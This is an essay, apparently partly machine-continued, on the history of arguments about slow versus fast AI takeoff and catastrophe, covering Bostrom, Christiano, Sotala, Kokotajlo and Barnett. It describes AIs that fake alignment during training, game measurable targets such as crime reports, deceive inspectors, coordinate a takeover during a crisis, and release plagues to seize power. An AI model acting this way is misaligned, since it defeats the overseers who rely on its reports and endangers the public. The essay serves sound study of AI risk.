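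But Bostrom thought a slow takeoff improbable. His reasoning starts from a simple ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. A takeoff is fast if that effort rises quickly, the system is easy to improve, or both.

He gives several reasons why resistance might be low just when an AI reaches human level. If a single missing insight is holding the field back, finding it could take a system straight past human ability. An AI that understood text as well as a ten-year-old but read at machine speed could master the Library of Congress in a few weeks. Its owners could also buy more computers. Effort would rise because success attracts money and researchers, and later because the AI does more of the work itself.

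Bostrom works through an example in which outside effort stays at a constant level c and the AI's ability, I, doubles every 18 months. For that to happen, resistance must fall in proportion as ability rises, so that dI/dt = cI. He then lets the AI contribute effort equal to its ability. From the point where it contributes as much as everyone else combined, which he calls the crossover, the equation is

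dI/dt = (c + I)I

The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and in the model ability becomes infinite 18 months after the crossover, although physical limits would stop it first. This takes months, so it counts as a moderate takeoff in Bostrom's terms, and the curve has no jumps. The result depends on resistance continuing to fall, which he admits nobody had established. He concludes that a fast or moderate takeoff looks more likely but that a slow one "cannot be excluded".

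### From a short lead to control of the world

Bostrom next considers how the speed of a takeoff affects whether one project gains a decisive strategic advantage. He compares the length of the takeoff with the usual lead of one project over the next. For six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union raced to develop, including the atomic bomb and the first human spaceflight, he estimates leads of one month to five years. A takeoff that lasts days would be over before the second project had started, while several projects would very probably be under way at the same time in one that lasts decades.

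A moderate takeoff could leave one project dominant or several in competition. In Bostrom's example, takeoff lasts a year, with nine months to the crossover and three more to strong superintelligence, and the leading project is six months ahead. When the leader finishes, its rival is still three months short of the crossover. Hanson had reasoned in 2008 that if takeoff lasts much longer than a typical lead, rivals will arrive while it is still going on. In Bostrom's example a rival does arrive during the takeoff, but it still loses because most of the growth comes at the end.

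The same reasoning no longer holds when takeoff is slow. If the curve keeps its shape but stretches over twenty years, its last quarter takes five years. The leader would need a lead of more than five years to finish before its rival reached the crossover, but the longest lead on Bostrom's list was about five years.

The argument for doom follows in a later chapter and has two other main premises. The orthogonality thesis is that high intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that an AI with almost any goal has reason to gather resources and stop people from interfering. So if the first superintelligence has a decisive lead and its makers have not got its goals right, it may well use up what humans need to live. The university seminar diagram *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* states the premise about power even more strongly, as the ability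 to take control of any resources on Earth, including humans.

Neither thesis is about takeoff speed or the number of AIs. Takeoff speed matters only to the premise about power, so someone who showed that misaligned AIs would gain enough power in a slow takeoff could keep the rest of the argument unchanged.

In the same chapter, Bostrom imagines AI systems improving over years or decades, driving cars and operating weapons. The smarter systems have fewer accidents, so engineers and officials conclude that smarter AI is safer AI. That stops being true once a system is smart enough to see that behaving well while it is weak will get it released. Bostrom calls its later change of behaviour the treacherous turn. If he is right, long experience with weaker systems could make people more confident without making them safer, which would weaken the main advantage of a slow takeoff. But this applies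 only to AIs that can hide their aims, and a slower takeoff also gives researchers more time to learn how to detect such AIs.

### The chapter on many winners

Chapter 11 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* covers multipolar outcomes. *Superintelligence 17*, a post from Katja Grace's reading group, summarizes the chapter's first part. Bostrom assumes that cheap substitutes for human workers arrive quickly, regulation is light, and property rights hold. Wages then fall to about the cost of running the substitutes, which may be less than a human needs to survive.

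He compares human workers to horses. Carriages and ploughs made horses more useful for a long time, until engines replaced the horses. The United States had about 26 million horses in 1915 and about 2 million in the early 1950s. Hanson had described the same two stages for human labour in an earlier growth model, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. At first computers do only the jobs they are best at, and wages rise as computers become more productive. Once computers can do most jobs, wages can fall as fast as computer prices.

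The economist Tyler Cowen, whom *Superintelligence 17* quotes as a dissenter, expected that smart machines would always complement people. Rich people who work well with machines would hire others as personal servants, coaches and companions. That might support many people for a long time, but only if human service stays valuable even when a machine can provide the same thing for less.

In Bostrom's scenario, the danger comes from population growth rather than from low wages alone. All income goes to the owners of capital, but there is so much of it that people who own even a little capital could become very rich, and a small fraction of the total could support everyone else. However, if every new mind receives a share of a common pool, the minds that copy themselves most will multiply until each has barely enough. Bostrom notes that this need not happen if parents have to provide for their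 offspring out of their own wealth.

One member of the reading group hoped that people could escape the trap by spreading through space. Another answered that the volume people can reach grows at most with the cube of time, while a population can grow exponentially and would eventually outgrow it.

Later in the chapter, Bostrom returns to his 2004 argument about minds that outsource themselves until nobody is left to benefit. He also considers a second transition, in which a world of many brain emulations develops a more powerful kind of AI and one party takes over. In that case, the multipolar period only postpones the book's main scenario.

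Tom Adamczewski later read *Superintelligence* as relying on a sudden jump, which is true of its main argument. But a reader in 2014 could also have built a case for worrying about slow takeoff from the book's treacherous turn, wage argument and discussion of population pressure. Bostrom doesn't say that catastrophe is the default result of a slow takeoff, and the multipolar chapter doesn't establish it. That chapter is about a world with many powers, however quickly it came about, and what happens to humans in it depends heavily on who owns what and how people regulate copying. One reader in the group took the chapter to mean that such a world could turn out either extremely good or extremely bad.

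### Slow takeoff as the better option

Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord published the essay *Strategic considerations about different speeds of AI takeoff* at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute on 12 August 2014. They asked which speed people should want, observing that there had been much more discussion of which speed was likely. They counted takeoffs of days to months as fast and of years to decades as slow, and concluded that slow takeoff was much better.

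Their first reason was that researchers working during a slow takeoff would know what form AI was taking, which researchers working beforehand don't, and this could make their work several times more valuable. The second and probably more important reason was that concern would spread through society, as it had over climate change, and might produce hundreds of times as much safety work as had been done before. They also expected a slow takeoff to leave many groups with AI. They weren't sure this was good overall, but thought it would roughly preserve the balance of power for a while and make a treacherous turn by any one system less dangerous.

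They thought catastrophe was much more likely after a fast takeoff than a slow one, so that P(C|F) − P(C|S) in the formula for total risk was large. That judgement assumes that more safety work would succeed and that people would act on the results. Climate change gives some reason to doubt the second assumption, because decades of widespread concern have produced a lot of research but far less agreement about emissions.

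Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore recommended that people push for a slow takeoff whenever they can influence the speed, but that safety researchers concentrate on fast takeoff, because few others will have time to help if it happens. They would even consider favouring AI modelled on the brain, which is harder to understand, if that also made it harder for the AI to improve itself.

They thought that the AI safety community had already adopted the advice about research. The scarcity of work on slow takeoff in 2014 is therefore poor evidence of what researchers believed about it, because someone who thought slow takeoff both likely and dangerous could still have had good reason to work on the fast case.

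### Losing influence without a jump

Eleven days later, Christiano's *Three impacts of machine intelligence* (2014) described the effects of AI he considered most important. He expected economic growth to speed up at least tenfold, human wages to fall very far, and human values to stop being the only thing steering the future. He thought these changes would come without "discrete jumps" but would still be quick by ordinary standards, with some four-year periods bringing more change than the previous two centuries.

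Christiano thought that growth and falling wages would probably benefit people on balance, provided that they stayed rich in absolute terms. He was optimistic about a future run by humans because, although many things shape the future, including asteroids and shifting continents, almost nothing except human desire pushes it consistently in a particular direction. He worried that automation could add other forces that push consistently towards ends that people don't share.

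His example is PepsiCo. It would be surprising today if PepsiCo controlled 30% of the world's resources and used them for a mission that no human cared about, because the company consists of people who work for other people. Without people to restrain it, an automated firm could keep pursuing profit because profit was once a useful target, even when no human benefited.

People could in principle supervise every such firm, but Christiano doubted that they could keep up. If 7 billion humans had to manage the equivalent of 7 trillion knowledge workers, each person would oversee a thousand, and ten thousand once the workforce grew to 70 trillion. AIs left to act on their own would outnumber and outperform the closely managed ones. He also expected that most people would not care much what values the machines had, and that some would be persuaded that machines deserve moral standing, so restricting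 them would come to look unjust.

Christiano called this the most speculative of the three effects and the one that coordination was most likely to prevent. He gave no probability of catastrophe, and he presented the concern as separate from foom, without claiming that fast and slow takeoff both lead to catastrophe. But he clearly stated, in the same summer that *Superintelligence* was published, that humans could lose control of the future without a sudden takeover. He credited Hanson and Carl Shulman for many of the points and said most were much older.

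Another writer may have held a similar view that year. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014) predicts a soft takeoff and still warns that a rogue AI might not respect human values. The essay dates from May 2014, but its author revised it until 2019, so the prediction may not have been in the first version.

### Misaligned machines or competition

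Some of these arguments depend on misalignment, while others describe dangers that would remain even if every AI did exactly what its owner wanted.

| Danger | Source | If every AI obeys its owner |
|---|---|---|
| People can no longer decide for themselves | Kaczynski, 1995 | Partly remains |
| An elite no longer needs everyone else | Kaczynski, 1995 | Remains |
| Robot industries price humans out | Moravec, quoted by Joy in 2000 | Remains for people who own too little |
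| Selection removes what people value | Bostrom, 2004 | Remains, and needs no AI apart from uploaded humans |
| Wages fall below subsistence | Bostrom, 2014 | Remains for people without capital or support |
| The treacherous turn | Bostrom, 2014 | Disappears |
| Human values lose influence | Christiano, 2014 | Mostly disappears |

Most of the older slow-transition arguments are about competition and power among owners, and solving the alignment problem would not answer them. Of the early arguments, these are the closest to what later writers called gradual disempowerment. Christiano's argument also requires machines whose goals people don't share, but those machines spread through competition and indifference, and none of them has to plan a takeover.

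Of these arguments, only the treacherous turn involves a misaligned AI deliberately turning on people after years of gradual progress. But Bostrom's AI strikes once it is strong enough to form a singleton, so the scenario still requires one system to get far ahead of everything that might stop it.

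## Gradual progress and takeover without a sudden jump, 2018–2019

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Christiano gave reasons to doubt that any AI would get as far ahead as Bostrom's treacherous turn requires. He expected weaker AI to transform the world first, which would leave the strongest system with a much smaller lead.

If Christiano was right, most of the case for catastrophe would have to rest on slow takeoff. The first people to revise that case kept the idea of an AI takeover but dropped the sudden jump. Kaj Sotala, a researcher funded by the Foundational Research Institute, had started this work in 2016, almost two years before Christiano's essay. Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes about AI forecasting, made a different argument in 2019.

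### Growth as a test of takeoff speed

Christiano proposed an economic test, under which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles over a one-year interval. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. At the 3% a year that Christiano used as the present rate, output doubles about every 23 years. Even a "slow" takeoff therefore includes four years of growth at roughly six times the present rate. In a fast takeoff, as he described it, growth goes from 3% a year to 3,000% "without stopping at 30%".

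The four-year interval has to end before the one-year interval begins. Otherwise almost any takeoff would count as slow, because output that doubles in one year has also doubled over the four years ending with that year, unless it shrank over the first three.

AI Impacts applied the test to the history of world output, looking for times when output doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. This seems to have happened between 4000 and 3000 BC, and most likely between 10,000 and 4000 BC, but at no other time. By this standard, even the Industrial Revolution was slow. Estimates of output in 4000 BC are rough, but the more recent record suggests that a fast takeoff would be very unusual.

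The test measures AI's effect on the economy, which can differ from progress in AI itself. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* raises the objection that AI could improve steadily for years while remaining too small a part of the economy to affect total growth. A commenter under the same post replied with a calculation. It assumed that AI can replace human workers perfectly, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and that AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 100% to 300% of human output. Over the preceding four years, AI output grows from almost nothing to 100% of human output, which nearly doubles the total. Ordinary growth in human output completes the doubling, so the takeoff counts as slow.

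The answer changes if AI output quadruples every year. With human output held at 1, the first one-year doubling comes when AI output goes from 0.5 to 2 and the total goes from 1.5 to 3. In the previous four years, the total grew by only about half. This takeoff is fast by Christiano's test, although AI output followed a smooth curve throughout. So the test doesn't distinguish a sudden jump from steep, continuous growth.

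### Why a slightly worse AI should come first

Christiano's main argument is that somebody will probably build a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI first, because slightly worse versions of things are easier to build. That version would have almost as much effect on economic growth and military power as the very powerful AI. The argument needs both claims, because a worse version that nobody could use would not make the transition more gradual.

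The history of technology mostly supports the first step. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* puts the base rate of large technological jumps low. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* compares guns, aircraft and nuclear weapons. Early guns were better than crossbows in some ways and worse in others, and they improved through many separate inventions. Powered flight arrived abruptly, partly because so few people were working on it and partly because there are few intermediate steps between a glider and an aeroplane. A nuclear bomb needs several breakthroughs at once to produce a chain reaction. AI is unlikely to repeat the history of flight, because anyone who expects it to be hugely valuable should also expect many people to work on it, but it could still resemble the bomb in needing several breakthroughs at once.

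The second step is more doubtful, because a bomb that almost works does much less damage than one that works. The transcript by Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) opens with Yudkowsky's running commentary on the essay, in which he argues against this step.

Christiano did not think recursive self-improvement was a good reason to expect a sudden jump. He argued that before there is an AI that can improve itself quickly, there will be a slightly worse one that can improve itself somewhat less quickly. AI would then speed up AI research a little at first and a great deal later, without the feedback starting suddenly.

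Christiano considered the comparison with chimpanzees, which Yudkowsky had used in 2008, the best argument against his view. According to this argument, AI might pass through a chimpanzee stage and be almost useless until shortly before it becomes overwhelming. Christiano answered that chimpanzees are nearly useless because evolution did not select them for usefulness. Evolution selects for reproductive success, which changes gradually, but other abilities can change very quickly as a side effect. AI developers will select for usefulness directly, so he expected it to rise more smoothly.

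*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* makes a good objection to Christiano's answer. Evolution can only take small steps, so if it produced a huge gain in ability, there must be places where a slight change in design makes an enormous difference, whatever evolution was selecting for at the time. Developers who look for the steepest improvement seem more likely than evolution to find such a place. They also rarely select for general intelligence itself, since they usually train on narrower measures. One commenter replied that evolution may have started selecting strongly for intelligence only very late, in which case the human record shows rapid progress but not necessarily a jump. A single case is weak evidence for either side, but the objection shows that Christiano's answer can't remove all the evidence for a jump.

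### What the essay left open

Even if all of this is correct, it only makes slow takeoff more likely and doesn't show that a slow takeoff would end badly. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano still gave fast takeoff about a one in three chance. Slow takeoff would then have about two thirds of the weight in the formula for total risk, but the essay doesn't estimate how likely a slow takeoff is to end in catastrophe.

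Christiano warned that a slow takeoff might still last only a few years, and that people could easily mishandle it if they hadn't prepared. But he expected them to see the change coming, try different approaches to safety and have time to make policy. He published accounts of how things might go wrong in 2019.

One reader of the essay argued that slow takeoff is worse in some respects. In a fast takeoff, the first well-aligned AI faces only humans and needs just enough ability to stop anyone from building a dangerous one. In a slow takeoff, it may have to compete with misaligned AIs already in operation, and any ability its makers gave up for safety puts it at a disadvantage. Christiano agreed that neither case was strictly easier. The reader's argument gives a reason to doubt that slow takeoff is safe, but little indication of how dangerous it is.

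### Taking over with a few decisive skills

Sotala (2016), in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, thought the question of whether takeoff would be hard or soft was too narrow. He asked instead which skills an AI would need to take over, and how good it would have to be at them. After a hard takeoff, an AI would be so superior at everything that these questions would be unnecessary. Without a hard takeoff, an AI could still take over if its ability to attack in some particular way exceeded humanity's ability to defend against it.

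In his example, an AI becomes better at biological warfare than people are at defending against it, and reasonably good at logistics and production. It releases plagues that devastate society, then uses drone factories it bought legally to build its own infrastructure and take over what people have abandoned. The AI could be mediocre at everything else, and it never has to redesign itself.

How big an edge an AI needs depends on whether attack is easier than defence. Sotala cites the security writer Bruce Schneier, who says that attackers usually put new technology to use first. Schneier adds that defenders have to stop every attack, while an attacker has to succeed only once. In an invented example, a hundred independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, have about a 63% chance of producing at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, because a failed attack alerts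 the defenders. Schneier also says that society has mostly won so far because attackers couldn't do enough damage to bring it down, but he leaves open whether that will last as technology advances.

An AI would also have to keep running after a takeover. If it depended on power stations run by people, killing those people would shut it down. In a comment on the post, Vadim Kosoy pointed out that this protection weakens as infrastructure becomes more automated, and that automation also gives an AI more systems to attack. A slow takeoff could therefore make this kind of takeover easier, because people would build the automated economy that an AI would need afterwards.

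An AI's goals affect how capable it has to be to take over. One that only wants to calculate digits of pi could use the crudest methods. One that cares about the happiness of people now alive would have to avoid killing many of them, and might need much more sophisticated abilities. By this reasoning, the AIs that care least about people need the least ability to become dangerous.

Sotala shows that the size of the overall gap in intelligence isn't decisive, but he mostly compares the AI with human defences. In a slow takeoff, people would also have other AIs to help them, some nearly as capable as the attacker. If those AIs improve defence as quickly as attack, a small edge may not be enough. Sotala doesn't estimate the probability that a small edge would be enough.

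### When rivals are a reason to attack early

In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, Sotala (2018) asks when an AI would turn against people. In Bostrom's scenario, it waits until it can win. But if several AIs could each take over given enough time, waiting gives a rival the chance to move first.

Suppose an AI has a 20% chance of success today and would have a 60% chance in two years, but is 80% sure that another AI will act before then and ruin its plans. Waiting gives it a 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% chance, so acting now is better. Rivals mattered in the 2008 debate mainly because they made success less likely, but in Sotala's account they also give an AI a reason to act early, even when its chances are poor.

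But AI attacks with poor chances of success would mostly fail, and the failures could warn people. Sotala's scenario "the wars of the desperate AIs" ends with society containing the AIs after they have done terrible damage. He introduces the term *major strategic advantage* for enough power to cause a global catastrophe with ten million or more deaths. A catastrophe of that minimum size is far less than extinction or permanent loss of control, but he suggests that such disasters could lead there by weakening institutions and making coordination harder, so that a later AI project goes even more badly wrong.

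He also doubted that an AI would have to escape from its makers. A company might release one for profit, or because it was confident that the AI was safe. An AI might also officially only give advice, but if that advice had never been wrong, no employee would risk their job by ignoring it. In the scenario he called "the gradual takeover", companies and governments hand over one function after another until they depend on AIs for everything. They know this is risky, but it is profitable, and the AIs are good at giving people what they want. This is close to the drift that Kaczynski described, but Sotala listed it alongside sudden takeovers.

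He had first drawn up such a list in April 2016, in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016), which names four ways that AIs could gain a decisive advantage. Three are sudden: a new algorithm puts spare computing power to use, an AI designs smarter AIs, or machines design ever faster machines. The first two resemble routes from the 2008 debate. In the fourth, power shifts to AIs gradually as businesses automate more work to save money, and the AIs "might not remain docile forever". Sotala argued that any of the four could be enough by itself, so people would have to guard against all of them.

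This is closer to a case split than anything in the 2008 debate, where Yudkowsky's separate routes all led to a hard takeoff. But Sotala shows only that there are several ways to fail, not that failure is likely however takeoff goes. If four independent routes each had a 10% chance of leading to disaster, the chance that at least one did would be about 34%, and people would still probably avoid disaster.

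### How a lead in time becomes a lead in power

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) answered people who cited Christiano to argue that no single project could dominate the world. They expected innovation to be spread across many projects, and the other projects to combine against any that pulled ahead. Kokotajlo accepted, for the sake of argument, Christiano's slogan that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He still gave at least a 30% chance that one project, or one AI, would be able to take over.

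Kokotajlo began by comparing armies across time using Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players. A player rated 400 points above another wins about 90% of the time. Kokotajlo thought that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest nation would have been rated at least 400 points above the entire world of 30 years earlier. His examples include Germany in 1939 against the world of about 1910, and the iron-hulled steamships that had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860.

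If 30 years' lead was enough then, and everything now happens 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between 3 years and about 4 months should be enough. The conversion is a simple multiplication:

| Lead over rivals | Equivalent if progress is 10 times faster | Equivalent if progress is 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5 years | 50 years |
| 1 year | 10 years | 100 years |
| 3 years | 30 years | 300 years |

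Kokotajlo's scenario is more optimistic about short leads than this. He imagines the leading project's advantage narrowing to six months, which he compares to 15 to 150 years in the Industrial Revolution, though the speeds he states give 5 to 50 years. Six months is equivalent to 30 years only if progress is at least 60 times faster, so the argument works only with a longer lead or a speed towards the upper end of Christiano's range.

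The conversion also treats a company like a country. Germany in 1939 had factories, trained soldiers and fuel as well as better designs. A laboratory might be 30 years ahead in AI research while its country is no more advanced than its neighbours. One commenter suggested asking whether a single company sent back 30 years in time could take over the world, or win it for its host country, which is much less obvious.

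### Secrets, sales and coalitions

Kokotajlo then had to explain how one project could get so far ahead without out-inventing the rest of the world. In his simple model, every project can use all published innovations plus those it has kept secret, so the project with the most secret innovations leads. If it also produces them fastest, its lead grows, even though everyone else combined invents far more.

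In the model, a lead can grow but may still be tiny. Suppose the world publishes 200 innovations a year, the leader keeps 12 to itself, and the runner-up keeps 10. After three years the leader has 636 innovations and the runner-up has 630. The runner-up gains 210 a year, so it is about ten days behind. If the world publishes only 10 a year while the leader keeps 60 and the runner-up keeps 40, the gap after three years is 60 innovations, or more than a year of the runner-up's progress. The argument is therefore much stronger if most progress happens in secret inside a few laboratories. Kokotajlo notes that the gap would widen further if having more innovations helped a project invent faster.

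Leaks and spies could close the gap. England failed to keep its early industrial technology at home because entrepreneurs and spies carried it abroad. Kokotajlo answers that whole economies leak much more than AI projects do. He also doubts that leaks would speed up 10 to 100 times along with everything else, since people would still work in ordinary companies and governments. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project but still built its first bomb four years after the United States. This is decent evidence that stolen secrets take time to use, though AI might speed up copying too.

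Christiano mainly objected that a company that hoards its technology should fall behind one that sells it and spends the revenue on more research. Kokotajlo had pointed out that AI companies could run at a loss for years, as DeepMind did at the time with its parent company's money. But a backer's money goes less far in a booming economy. If world output doubles every year, a fixed fortune shrinks to an eighth of its former share of the economy in three years. Another commenter suggested that a company could earn revenue and keep its technology secret by selling the use of an AI without revealing how it works, as Google does with search.

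Kokotajlo's best reply was that a government could tax the economic boom and spend the money on a secret project, whose funding would grow with the economy. Christiano already agreed that a major power might pull ahead and win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress accelerated. By the end they disagreed mostly about private companies, so a sizeable part of Kokotajlo's argument remains unrefuted.

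He thought rivals would struggle to unite, because they would have to share research among themselves while keeping it from the leader. If they did unite, their coalition might itself dominate the world. Christiano thought such a coalition would look more like the ordinary world economy, in which case it would hardly be a takeover.

Kokotajlo's 30% is the chance that somebody *could* take over. A project with a well-aligned AI might choose not to, so catastrophe also requires a misaligned AI that uses its advantage. If the chance of that is one half, this route adds about 15 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe in a slow takeoff. That would be serious, but far from enough to make catastrophe likely.

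### What continuous progress rules out

A month later, Matthew Barnett's essay *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019) distinguished gradual progress from several things people had assumed came with it. He calls a takeoff continuous if AI develops roughly as past progress would suggest, with no project suddenly producing something far more capable than anything before it.

A gradual takeoff can still be quick. Programs that generate images of faces went from poor black-and-white pictures in 2014 to nearly photographic ones in late 2018, through many small improvements. A gradual takeoff can also include recursive self-improvement, since slightly weaker AIs would already exist when the first self-improving one became powerful. It also allows great inequality of power. Rifles improved only a little each decade, yet European countries that could manufacture them conquered much of the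 world.

Barnett still thought that takeoff speed matters for safety. If one AI might suddenly leap ahead, its makers have to get its goals right the first time. If each AI is only slightly better than the last, people can use existing AIs to watch the new one and shut it down if it misbehaves. He thought failures would then look less like world domination and more like a bad product launch, such as that of Windows Vista. On this view, someone who comes to expect continuous progress should worry less about a first failure that nobody can undo.

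A strong objection in the comments on *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* is that an AI too weak to win can quietly influence the design of later systems so that they share its aims, in addition to behaving well and waiting, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn. If the usual way of building AI produces misaligned systems, most of the AIs that monitor other AIs will eventually be misaligned too. Barnett replied that some AIs would try to take over and fail before any succeeded, and that people would learn from those failures. The objector accepted that weaker systems would probably give some warning.

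Warnings may not stop anyone, though. Another commenter imagined a scenario in which developers know how to build superhuman AIs but not how to align them. As long as these AIs can't take over, they mostly follow instructions, so they are worth a lot of money. Each company that deploys more of them gets the revenue and adds only a little to the danger everyone faces. At some hard-to-predict point, the AIs together become powerful enough to take control.

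One participant thought developers could probably solve the problem if they had a cheap and reliable test for misalignment. Another expected even a careful project with a lead of several years to fail by default. Its AIs would keep failing the tests, and nobody would know how to fix the underlying fault. The team would lose its lead, ignore some of the results, or keep patching until an AI found a way to pass without being safe.

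Unlike Sotala's and Kokotajlo's scenarios, the scenario of many misaligned AIs does not require any single AI or project to get ahead of the others. But AIs from different companies might have different goals, and the commenter who proposed the scenario did not explain why they would side with one another against people.

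## Christiano's two failure stories of 2019

Christiano described a world of many misaligned AIs in *What failure looks like*, published on 17 March 2019, about six months before Barnett's readers discussed one. In Part I, people gradually lose the ability to steer society, although no AI is trying to take control from them. In Part II, influence-seeking AIs spread through the economy and then turn on people during a crisis. Christiano wrote that catastrophe would probably not come from a single malicious AI that surprises its makers and quickly gains a decisive advantage.

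Both stories assume that people fail to solve intent alignment, the problem of getting AIs to try to do what their makers want. In the comments, Christiano said his median expectation was that people would solve it well enough to avoid catastrophe.

### Steering by what people can measure

Christiano expected machine learning to widen the existing gap between goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't, because it works by trying many possibilities and keeping whatever scores well. For example, a political campaign can try many ways of persuading Bob to vote for Alice and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob find out whether electing Alice would bring about the society he wants is much harder, because no quick result shows whether the help was any good.

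Policing is one of his examples, illustrated here with invented numbers. A city has 1,000 burglaries a year, and residents report 600 of them. The police ask an AI for ways to reduce the number of reports. Better patrols would prevent a tenth of the burglaries and cut reports to 540. A longer reporting form would discourage a quarter of the victims who now report, cutting reports to 450. An AI judged by the number of reports will recommend the longer form, even though the city will still have 1,000 burglaries.

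People would probably catch a trick this crude. Donald Hobson, who used the longer form as an example in the comments, expected people to notice and fix one such fault after another. He didn't think the result would serve them much worse than modern capitalism does. But he assumed that the AIs would learn only by trial and error and never act outside a fixed range of actions.

Christiano agreed that corrections would work for a while. The city could stop counting reports and ask residents how safe they feel, but then the easiest way to improve the figure might be to spread reassuring news. Each correction also removes only the tricks that people can detect. Eventually the system becomes too complicated for people to check, so the city trains a second AI to check the first, but the city has to judge the second AI by some measure too.

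If the same thing happens in companies and legislatures, anyone who wants to change course has to rely on information from the systems they want to change. Christiano thought some states might slow down anyway, but would then fall behind economically and militarily. People would get richer for a while, and experts could reasonably disagree about whether anything was wrong, so there might never be a moment when everyone recognized the failure.

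Tobias Baumann pointed out in the comments that institutions pursued what they could measure long before machine learning, and that a generally intelligent AI should be able to pursue goals that are hard to measure. Christiano replied that he was describing the most likely failure of a few particular technologies, and that AI in general need not have this weakness. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought people might solve the problem by default, using AI to improve their own reasoning.

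Another reason for doubt is an observation by the researcher Ben Garfinkel, reported by Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020). Since the Industrial Revolution, people have relied on such measures more and more and optimized them harder, yet life has kept getting better. This is good evidence that pursuing crude measures doesn't by itself ruin a society. It is weaker evidence against Part I, because throughout that period people could usually find out for themselves whether, say, crime had fallen. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was more pessimistic about this history and thought Part I described a decline already under way.

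### AIs that seek influence

Training rewards good performance without showing what produced it. Christiano later gave the example of an AI that wants to make paperclips in the very long run. The AI realizes that it must do well in training to get the chance, so it earns the same score as an AI that simply wants to do its job, and training keeps it.

Christiano said he didn't know how often training would produce influence-seekers. Many different goals give an AI a reason to seek influence, whereas the goal its makers intended is a narrow target. But training changes systems a little at a time, so an AI might acquire roughly the right goals before it is clever enough to fake them. He thought it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers made a serious effort to prevent it.

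Suppose one such AI schedules deliveries. It does the job very well, because good work brings it more customers, and over several years supermarkets, hospitals and the army come to depend on it. Other influence-seeking AIs run factories and trade shares. Now and then one of them misjudges what it can get away with and steals its owners' money. The authorities shut it down and give its work to AIs that seem more trustworthy, which makes seeming trustworthy the best way to gain influence. Once the AIs can outwit human inspectors, the authorities need AI inspectors, and training may have made those seek influence too.

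Then a cyberattack cuts off power to several regions. Some automated systems face conditions unlike anything in their training and break down, and their failures disrupt others. The delivery AI has cooperated until now because it gained more by doing so. If society can no longer recover from so many failures at once, the AI gains more by controlling what comes afterwards. A general orders fuel sent to the hospitals, but it goes somewhere else, and the systems the general would use to respond also ignore orders.

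Christiano expected the collapse to come during a war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack, because people would first become unable to recover when they were already weakened. Unlike an ordinary accident, the collapse would leave behind capable influence-seeking AIs that people probably couldn't get rid of. He thought much the same could happen without visible destruction if the AIs gained control legally or by deception.

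He also doubted that people would get enough warning. If they quickly corrected every small failure, they might never see a medium-sized one before the large one. This counts against Barnett's later hope that people would learn from AIs that tried to take over and failed.

The crisis partly explains why AIs from different companies would act at the same time, since they could all respond to the same opportunity without a shared plan. The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that the AIs with the most influence also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they should want to police one another. He added that the world might not recover if every national leader launched a coup at once, but that doesn't make simultaneous coups likely. Wei Dai, a frequent contributor to these debates, answered with China's Warlord Era, when many military commanders seized power without especially strong coordination.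 AIs might also expect people to take back their lost influence unless the AIs acted first.

Ngo thought that AIs as powerful as today's companies would find it difficult to coordinate, while AIs as powerful as countries would find it fairly easy. After rereading *What failure looks like* about a year later, Ngo had less confidence in the scenario, because Christiano hadn't said whether the AIs would need control of armies or infrastructure, or how well they would have to cooperate to stop people from dealing with them one at a time. This criticism is fair, since a shared opportunity may explain why the AIs act together but doesn't show that they would win.

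### What each story needs

| Requirement | Part I | Part II |
|---|---|---|
| AIs that want power | No | Yes |
| Wide use of AI before things go wrong | Yes | Yes |
| People can't tell what the AIs are really doing | Yes, because the measures still look good | Yes, until the AIs turn on them |
| Many AIs stop obeying at about the same time | No | Yes |
| A quick final phase | No | Yes |
| Why people can't reverse it | They depend on the systems they would need to correct | The remaining AIs are too capable to remove |

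Part I needs neither a hostile AI nor a sudden event, so it is the purer argument about slow takeoff. It is weaker at showing that the failure would be permanent, because people who still hold power might eventually find a way to use it. Christiano later wrote that misaligned power-seeking is the main way a Part I failure would become permanent. If he is right, the catastrophe in Part I depends largely on the kind of AI described in Part II.

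Zack M. Davis, a LessWrong writer, recognized Part II as Bostrom's treacherous turn, with different systems across society each carrying out part of it. No single system needs the decisive lead that Bostrom's AI needed, but many have to turn against humans at about the same time.

### Gradual power and sudden loss of control

Part II ends so quickly that it can look like a story about fast takeoff. In an online discussion in November 2019, Buck Shlegeris, then a researcher at MIRI, called the two stories a reasonable description of what would go wrong if takeoff is slow. Ben Pace was surprised, because Part II seemed to describe a hard takeoff. Shlegeris answered that in a hard takeoff AIs suddenly control far more resources, whereas in Part II their power grows gradually and only the loss of human control is sudden. He compared this to an army that grows stronger day by day until it can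 overthrow the president.

Suppose that a coup succeeds only if the plotters command more than half the army, and that their share grows by five percentage points a year. When it rises from 48% to 53%, the plotters are only slightly stronger, but they can now overthrow the president. So Shlegeris's distinction holds, and a slow takeoff can end in a sudden takeover. But people who watch AI improve gradually may not know how close they are to losing control, especially if the AIs hide how much they command.

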